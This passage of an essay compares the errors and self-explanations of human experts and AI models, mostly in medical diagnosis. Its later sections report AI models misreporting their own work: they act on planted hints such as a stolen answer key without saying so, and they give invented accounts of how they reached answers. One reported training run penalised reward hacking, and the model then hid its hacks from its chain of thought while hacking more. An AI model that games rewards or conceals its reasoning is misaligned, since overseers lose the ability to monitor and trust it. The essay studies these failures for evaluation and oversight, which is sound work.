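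A model with fixed settings can give the same answer every time. Language models often include some randomness, but they still repeat many of their mistakes. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested this by having models follow a path in a picture and list the colours along it. Agreement between repeated runs of the same model, measured by κ, ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed, they gave the same wrong list between 42 and 74 percent of the time, depending on the model.

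Repeatable mistakes help testers, because an error they find today will probably still be there tomorrow. But repeatability also makes it less useful to ask the model again. A hospital learns that a case is doubtful when a radiologist changes her mind on a second reading, but it gets no such warning when a model repeats the same wrong answer.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that AI systems lack the signs, such as hesitation and self-doubt, by which people recognise that an authority may be failing. A doctor can say that she isn't sure, or order another test. Other people can use these signs of doubt to decide which judgments to check, even when nobody can explain the judgments.

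But doctors' confidence can be a poor guide to their accuracy. Ashley Meyer and colleagues (2013), in *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, gave 118 doctors two easier and two harder cases to diagnose. The doctors were right about 55 percent of the time on the easier cases and 6 percent on the harder ones. Their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10, so a colleague relying on it could hardly have told which cases they had misdiagnosed.

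Many models output a score that indicates their uncertainty. Researchers can check whether these scores are calibrated, for example whether about 10 percent of patients given a 10 percent risk of a disease have it. Chuan Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were often overconfident, but that rescaling their outputs with a single number largely corrected this, which is easier than recalibrating a doctor. However, the correction depends on new data being similar to the training data. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that calibration worsened as the data became less similar, which is when people most need a warning.

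A score also may not show whether the model found nothing or couldn't tell. In Moshina and colleagues' study, the model gave a low risk score to 19 of the 46 cancers. For 12 of these, the reviewers found no sign at the cancer site that would have justified further tests. Those low scores were reasonable summaries of what the images showed, but they didn't indicate whether dense tissue might be hiding something, which a radiologist can note in her report.

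Disagreement between different judges is another sign of a possible mistake. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, suggest that a hospital could call in a second doctor only when the first is unsure or disagrees with a group of language models. Nobody needs to know why they disagree for this to work, but the doctor and the models must seldom make the same mistake.

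### Models in new hospitals

The clearest evidence for Hill's worry comes from models that do well where their developers trained them and worse elsewhere. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

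A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on images from hospitals in Indiana. A likely reason, the researchers found, is that the network could improve its score by recognising the hospital, which didn't help in Indiana. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH images, and networks could identify an image's source more than 99.9 percent of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have given an AUC of 0.861 without any medical information from the X-rays.

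Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee reported a similar problem in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Their models appeared to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays, but they relied partly on features unrelated to the disease and did much worse on images from other hospitals.

Doctors also take account of where they work. A doctor at a hospital that treats a lot of pneumonia should suspect it more readily, and this makes her more accurate there. Unlike the network, she knows when she has moved to Indiana, and she can separate, at least roughly, what she sees in an X-ray from what she expects at that hospital. The network combined both in a single score.

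Xu and colleagues' results suggest that human perception is also steadier in general. The models they tested were usually more accurate than people on clear pictures, but people's accuracy varied less across types of distortion. This supports the idea that people's shared way of seeing helps them cope with unfamiliar conditions.

Still, new equipment can make experts fail in new ways. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model of a human head. Some used a normal display, and others used one that outlined important structures such as arteries and nerves. Those with the outlines steered more accurately, but only 1 of 15 noticed either of two unexpected problems, a loose screw and a displaced optic nerve, compared with 12 of 17 with the normal display. A record of steering accuracy would have shown only the improvement.

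### When a second reader makes the same mistake

Many screening programmes protect patients from individual mistakes by having two people read each mammogram. How well this works depends on correlated errors, which are errors that two judges make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. If each reader misses a share m of cancers and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is:

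m² + r × m(1 − m)

Suppose each of two readers misses 20 percent of cancers. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If the correlation is 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12 percent. The second reader then catches only two fifths, instead of four fifths, of the cancers the first one missed. Nobody could discover this by examining the two readers' records separately, because each still misses 20 percent.

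A hospital may therefore do better with a less accurate second reader who makes different mistakes from the first. If the first reader misses 20 percent of cancers, the second misses 30 percent, and their errors are independent, both miss only 6 percent. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which a second reader can increase. Mistakes that no human would make are hard to foresee, but a human working alongside the model is more likely to catch them for the same reason.

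Zöller and colleagues found this pattern in medical diagnosis. They compared 40,762 diagnoses by doctors with those of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 written cases. Each model listed up to five possible diagnoses. When a model's list missed the right diagnosis, an individual doctor named it in 30 to 38 percent of cases. When a doctor missed it, a model included it in 31 to 51 percent of cases. Adding one doctor improved every model's results, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average doctor.

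The models agreed more with one another than with doctors, especially when they were wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency on a much larger scale, using multiple-choice tests. One public leaderboard covered 71 models and used questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company tended to be more alike. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so buying a second model from a competitor may protect a hospital less than it expects.

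Some of this agreement may arise because certain questions are hard and certain wrong answers are tempting, as when unrelated students make the same mistakes in an exam. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from two leaderboards with a statistical model that allows for the difficulty of each question and answer. Most of the unexplained agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than the statistical model predicted.

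However, researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no unexplained agreement, but it reappeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that they cannot tell from the data which interpretation is right. The distinction matters less for a patient. If two readers both miss 12 percent of cancers, the harm is the same whether those cancers were difficult or the readers shared a quirk. It matters for Hill's argument because only a shared quirk would show that machines fail in a way of their own.

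People's errors overlap too. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who diagnosed cancer without AI were right 67.8 percent of the time on average. Their majority votes were right 70.5 percent of the time, but would have been right 75.6 percent of the time if the participants' errors had been independent. AI assistance during the task made the participants more accurate and their remaining errors less alike.

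Copies of a single model overlap far more. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between separate runs of the same model on forecasting questions. For n equally good forecasters whose errors have correlation r, a standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters they are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Someone who saw all ten agree might feel much more confident than the evidence justified.

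### One model in every hospital

Widespread use of one model turns this overlap into a problem for whole countries. Imagine 1,000 people with a cancer that both clinicians and a certain model miss 20 percent of the time. Wherever they go first, 200 of them will wrongly hear that they are healthy. Suppose they still feel ill and visit another hospital. This table shows how many would get the wrong answer again:

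| Who judges at the two hospitals | Missed at the first | Missed at both |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with independent errors | 200 | 40 |
| Clinicians whose errors correlate at 0.5 | 200 | 120 |
| The same model, which always repeats its answer | 200 | 200 |

The model is exactly as accurate as the clinicians, but it makes a second opinion worthless and errors harder to discover. If clinicians vary, some will recognise cancers that others miss and can warn their colleagues. If every hospital relies on the same model, there may be nobody left whose correct diagnoses reveal what the model is missing. The harm may also fall repeatedly on the same kind of patient, such as people with an unusual form of the disease, whereas varied clinicians would have spread it more widely.

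Economists and computer scientists who study this situation call it algorithmic monoculture. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can seem the best choice to each organisation and still leave society worse off than independent judges who are less consistent would.

Kim and colleagues illustrated the danger with a simulated job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. If all the firms used one model with the same job description, the figure would be 75 percent, because every firm would choose the same people. Firms with good judgment would also agree to some extent, since some of the rejected applicants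 were presumably unsuitable. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg have argued that a monoculture can even benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers have more employers to choose from. Patients get no comparable benefit when hospitals make the same mistake.

A shared model does have one advantage, because a single investigation can uncover a fault that affects every hospital using it. But someone has to keep looking for faults, and hospitals need to compare the model with a judge that has different weaknesses, such as a clinician or a sufficiently different model.

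### Is human judgment "stable and uniform"?

Hill's description is nearly the opposite of what happens when the same case is repeated. Experienced radiologists often contradict their own earlier reports, while a fixed model can repeat its answer exactly. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested also made more uniform errors than people did. Hill's worry about rapid change applies mainly when developers replace a model, as they did with the mammography software.

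Hill's claim holds up better for new settings. People's perceptual errors tend to resemble other people's more than most models' errors do, and people's accuracy seems more consistently robust to changes in the images. The pneumonia networks failed in Indiana for a reason that would hardly have occurred to someone used to working with radiologists. Demanding more evidence from a model than from a qualified radiologist before using it somewhere new is not a double standard, because the measured difference between them gives hospitals a good reason to do so.

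That evidence should come mainly from broader testing. Testing the networks on the Indiana images exposed their weakness without anyone having to understand how they worked. Two readers have to be tested on the same cases to find out whether they miss the same cancers, because explaining each reader's judgment would not reveal how often they fail together. Calibration also has to be measured. The same applies to people. The radiologists who missed the gorilla could not have mentioned it when explaining their reports, and Drew, Võ and Wolfe found this gap in their attention by planting the gorilla in the images.

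Explanations can still suggest what to test, as the snow in the wolf photographs did, and can help developers repair a fault. Zech and colleagues could not tell from the drop in accuracy in Indiana alone that the networks could recognise hospitals. Once they had established that, developers knew to collect images from more hospitals and to check whether a model's accuracy depended on where the images came from.

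Hospitals could test radiologists and models the same way, by regularly mixing scans with known answers into ordinary work. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. The hospital tests would have to include cases from other hospitals, rare diseases and abnormalities outside the area a radiologist was asked to examine, because an ordinary sample contains too few of these to show how well the radiologist or the model would handle them.

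## How models' explanations compare with people's

An explanation helps a tester find a judge's weak points only if it reflects how the judge decides. Experts' explanations often don't, and defenders of parity argue that nobody should demand better from models. The models they first had in mind could not explain themselves. These models typically classified images or scored applicants, and a separate program such as LIME produced the explanations. Language models state reasons in words, so researchers can now study those reasons in much the same way as psychologists have studied people's.

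### Reasons that can affect the answer

A separate explaining program has to infer from the outside what the model is doing. Peters quotes Cynthia Rudin's objection that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the model unnecessary. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* lists further criticisms. Many popular methods give unstable explanations, and Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some, including the widely used SHAP, can do no better than random guessing for inferring how a network behaves. Methods suited to a particular task, such as altering the input and observing the output, can be much more reliable.

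A language model uses the same network for its answer and its explanation. If it answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation is post hoc, like most of the human explanations that psychologists have studied. But reasoning models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps, before they answer. Each piece of text a language model produces depends on the text before it, so a reason it has already written down can influence its answer, unlike an explanation from LIME.

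A model may still settle on an answer early and write steps that merely lead up to it. To check for this, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, or inserted mistakes into it, and watched whether the answers changed. According to Richard Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the answers depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and much less in others. Nobody can do this experiment on a doctor, because the only way to put a false step into her thoughts is to have her hear or read it.

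### The altered-factor test

The altered-factor test checks whether the reasons a person or model gives for a decision predict what they decide when someone changes the factors in the case. Suppose a reader, human or model, reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray and cites a shadow at the base of the left lung. A tester hides the shadow and asks for a new verdict. If the reader still reports pneumonia, the shadow probably wasn't the deciding factor. The tester should also change things the reader didn't mention, such as the hospital's marker in the corner of the image. If that reverses the verdict, the explanation left out something important.

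A single altered image is weak evidence about why a reader reached a verdict. The reader may have had two good reasons, so removing one changes nothing, or the edit may leave a smudge that looks like disease. Verdicts also vary between readings, so the tester has to present each version several times. This is much easier with a model than with a radiologist, who may remember the image.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this idea into a score for language models. For each fact in a question, they estimate how much the model's answers shift when they remove or change it:

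effect = Σ P(answer after the change) × ln [P(answer after the change) / P(answer before)]

The sum runs over the possible answers, and the result is averaged over the different changes. If a model reports pneumonia in 80 percent of runs with the shadow visible and 50 percent with it hidden, the effect is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. If hiding the shadow changes nothing, the effect is 0. Matton and colleagues also count how often the model's explanations imply that the fact mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures across the facts in a question, so a model scores well if its explanations cite the more influential facts more often.

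In one of their examples, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74 percent of runs. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it preferred the older applicant, now a woman, in 70 percent. Its explanations often cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

They then tested three models on 30 medical exam questions about patients, removing one fact at a time and collecting 50 answers to each version. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These scores are imprecise because there were so few questions, and the 90 percent interval for Claude runs from 0.01 to 0.59. One question was about a young woman with signs of an eating disorder who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Claude's explanations almost always cited her blood pressure and pulse,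 which had little effect on its answers. They never mentioned that she was alert when she arrived at hospital, the fact that affected its answers most.

### Hints that models use without mentioning

These three models date from 2023 and 2024, and none was a reasoning model. Researchers have mostly tested reasoning models with a simpler version of the same idea, by adding a factor to the question and checking whether the model's explanation acknowledges the factor's influence. Young gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first as written and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was that it came from a stolen answer key. When a model switched to the wrong answer, Young checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

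Across 10,276 such switches, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7 percent of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often than smaller ones. The models acknowledged the stolen key in 79.4 percent of cases but the professor in only 53.9 percent. When the hint was a claim that the model had given the answer in an earlier conversation, the rate was 35.5 percent.

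How candid a model seems depends heavily on the test. Young's study followed one by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In 2025 they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25 percent of the time. They also tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as did Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*. The results for that one model range widely:

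| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | Share of influenced answers that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Young, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge | 74.8% |
| Young, with a keyword search and a panel of three models | 94.8% |

Young attributes the difference from Chen and colleagues' results partly to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. So no single figure for models' faithfulness can be compared with a figure for people. Comparing models within one study is more informative. Chua and Evans found that a DeepSeek model without reasoning training described a hint's influence only 7 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for R1.

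The final answer a user sees may also disclose much less than the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, Young's models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 percent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93 percent of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. Young thinks the models suppress the admission, but the questions asked them to select one option, and people answering multiple-choice questions don't usually explain their choices either.

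The hint experiments closely resemble older ones on people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a 2023 study in which every example in the prompt listed the correct answer first. The models began to favour the first option but gave other reasons for choosing it, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings. Young's models credited their hints more often than Maier's subjects credited the swinging cord, but the models' hints were written out in plain words. A fairer comparison would give students the same questions with the same remark about the professor.

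Another limitation of hint experiments is that they only catch omissions. A model can mention the hint and still invent the rest of its reasoning. Models can also give unfaithful explanations when no hint is planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary questions and looked for signs of unfaithfulness, such as giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

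### When training changes the explanation

Developers can unintentionally make a model's stated reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, unrelated to any released product, in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended) affected the model's chain of thought. According to a passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

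If the signs of hacking are proportional to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1), while openly mentioned ones fell by about a tenth. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the chain of thought, so the penalty probably caused the drop. This result comes from one small run, and other kinds of training pressure may have different effects.

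Peters expects that people will tend to bring their conduct into line with the reasons they state. Nearly the reverse happened here, as the pressure changed what the model stated while its conduct got worse. People can react this way too. If a hospital disciplined every doctor who admitted to skipping a step in an examination, fewer doctors would soon admit to it, but their examinations might not become more complete. But developers can directly train the text in which a model reasons, whereas a hospital can't adjust a doctor's inner monologue. The chain of thought is therefore useful evidence only as long as developers don't reward it for looking good.

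Visible reasoning may also become scarcer. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models. In 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper asking developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. If models do more of their reasoning internally, their explanations will be more like those of an expert describing a process she can't observe.

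### Do models know more about themselves than outsiders do?

Researchers have also tested models against Nisbett and Wilson's standard that a self-report must be more accurate than an outsider's guess, with mixed results. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review, a 2024 study found that specially trained models predicted properties of their own outputs better than another model with the same information. But in a grammar experiment described in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model's judgments about sentences matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

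The most careful positive result comes from Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025). They trained two language models to choose on behalf of fictional characters, for example between flats that differed in natural light and quiet. Each character had random preferences, which the models were never told and had to learn from examples of choices. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) explains that the researchers then asked the models how strongly each feature counted, and compared the answers with the weights that best fitted the models' choices.

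The correlations were 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for models without the training. Because the preferences were random, nobody could guess them from common sense, as outsiders could in Nisbett and Bellows's job study. The models also made their choices and gave their reports in separate sessions, so they could not infer the preferences from their earlier choices. However, *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that training may have stored a fact about the character's tastes as well as the habit of choosing by them. The model might then recall that fact without observing how it chooses.

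*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that a self-report counts as introspection only if the internal state it describes helped to cause the report. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey tested for this causal link in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces inside a model, added that pattern while the model was doing something else, and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. When the pattern came from text in capital letters, one model reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept". But even with the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20 percent of the time.

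Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason. This suggests that the model's answer drew at least partly on its earlier activity, and not just on whether the word fitted. But the reason it gave, though it sounded sincere, was false, as were the reasons people gave for choosing a face they had rejected.

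### Adding two numbers

The most precise comparison between a model's explanation and its processing comes from arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable imitation of the model's internal components, traced how those components influenced one another, and checked their account by suppressing components in the original model. They found two parallel paths that together produced the answer, 95. One estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9.

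When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. It had presumably learned this explanation from human-written text, while it learned to add separately. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) argues more generally that if people and models solve a task differently, a model that imitates human explanations may reveal little about its own process.

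The false explanation would pass the altered-factor test. If someone changes 36 to 37, both the school method and the model's real method give 96. The test measures whether an explanation predicts behaviour, and any two methods that always give the same answer predict it equally well. A user who wants to check the sum needs only the school method. But that explanation would mislead an engineer who wanted to know which sums the model is likely to get wrong, because rough estimates of size and forgotten carries cause errors on different sums.

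People may be just as wrong about how they do arithmetic. Someone who works out 36 + 59 by adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1 might tell a teacher that they carried the 1. In the model's case, researchers could check the explanation by examining its internal computation.

### A shared test that is still missing

No published study seems to have given experts and current models the same cases, altered the same factors and compared how well each group's explanations predicted the results. The existing evidence comes from different tasks. The scores Matton and colleagues found for models on medical cases fall well within the range of correlations that Nisbett and Bellows found for people, but that range was very wide. Plunkett and colleagues used almost the same method as the study of the Plymouth doctors, but they tested reports of preferences that had just been trained into the models, while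 the doctors had developed theirs over years of practice.

A test that both models and doctors could take would not be hard to design. Matton and colleagues' exam questions describe each patient in a paragraph, so doctors could read the same versions with the same facts removed. Each doctor would see only one version of a case per session, to limit the influence of memory. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses another format that would suit both. A model answers a question, then changes the question as little as possible so that its answer would be different. Researchers then ask the altered question to see whether the answer changes. A radiologist could likewise say what would have to be missing from a scan for her to call it normal, then read such a scan a month later.

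Until someone does this, there is no direct support for the claim that models' explanations are worse than people's, or for Zerilli's suggestion that they are no less faithful.

### What copying and opening a model make possible

People can examine models more thoroughly than they can examine human experts. Developers can make identical copies of a model, so in one afternoon one copy can decide a case, another can explain the decision, and a thousand more can judge altered versions of the case. A bank can rerun its credit model with a higher income and tell a rejected applicant whether that would have changed the decision, while a loan officer can only guess what she would have decided. These methods don't require access to the model's internals, so a hospital or regulator can use them on a commercial product.

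Examining a model's internals can reveal things that even its developers did not know. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the sequences of moves it chose from those it considered and rejected (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, 2025). They kept patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that a second network could learn from a few example positions.

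They then gave four top grandmasters puzzles based on these patterns, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and tested them on new puzzles. All four improved, though with so few players and no comparison group, some of the improvement may have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Still, the result suggests that people can learn some of the concepts an opaque model uses, even concepts that have no name. The grandmasters learned from examples, like Polanyi's medical student, and may not be able to put the new idea into words either, so a concept may remain opaque even after people learn it.

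Examining models' internal computation has been slow and incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that working out how the model handled a short one could take hours. Outsiders also need the developer's permission to examine a commercial model's internals. Progress on these methods could still settle questions that self-reports leave open. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, which uses Plunkett and colleagues' set-up, reports that researchers can measure from a model's computation alone whether its self-report is grounded in its decision-making.

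### More demands or more trust?

Günther and Kasirzadeh cite the relative ease of inspecting machines as a reason to demand more of them. The altered-factor test supports a limited version of this argument. A developer can check with little effort whether a model's explanations predict its behaviour, while the same check on a radiologist would take months of her time. This difference in effort is relevant, so a hospital can reasonably ask a supplier for these results without asking every radiologist for them. But it cannot reasonably ask for a complete and intelligible account of each decision, because nobody yet knows how to produce one for a large network.

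Inspection can also justify more trust, but only once someone has done it and the results are good. If tests showed that a mammography model relied on signs of disease and ignored the make of the scanner, a hospital would have a reason beyond the model's track record to trust it, which hospitals rarely have for a radiologist. If tests showed that it relied on the make of the scanner instead, the hospital should trust it less, even if its record so far was excellent.

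If Claude's answers about patients are accurate but its stated reasons are unreliable, a doctor may still be justified in relying on the answers, as she would be with an equally accurate model that gave no reasons. But she should not use the reasons to decide which answers to accept. The supplier might do better to leave the reasons out, since a fluent explanation can persuade her to accept a wrong answer she would otherwise have checked.

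If regulators demand explanations and approve models whose stated reasons look respectable, developers will have a motive to train models to give such reasons. Google's experiment suggests that the models could then keep using shortcuts that their stated reasons omit. A rule that scored how well a model's stated reasons matched its behaviour would be harder to game, provided the testers chose the altered cases themselves and kept them secret until the test.
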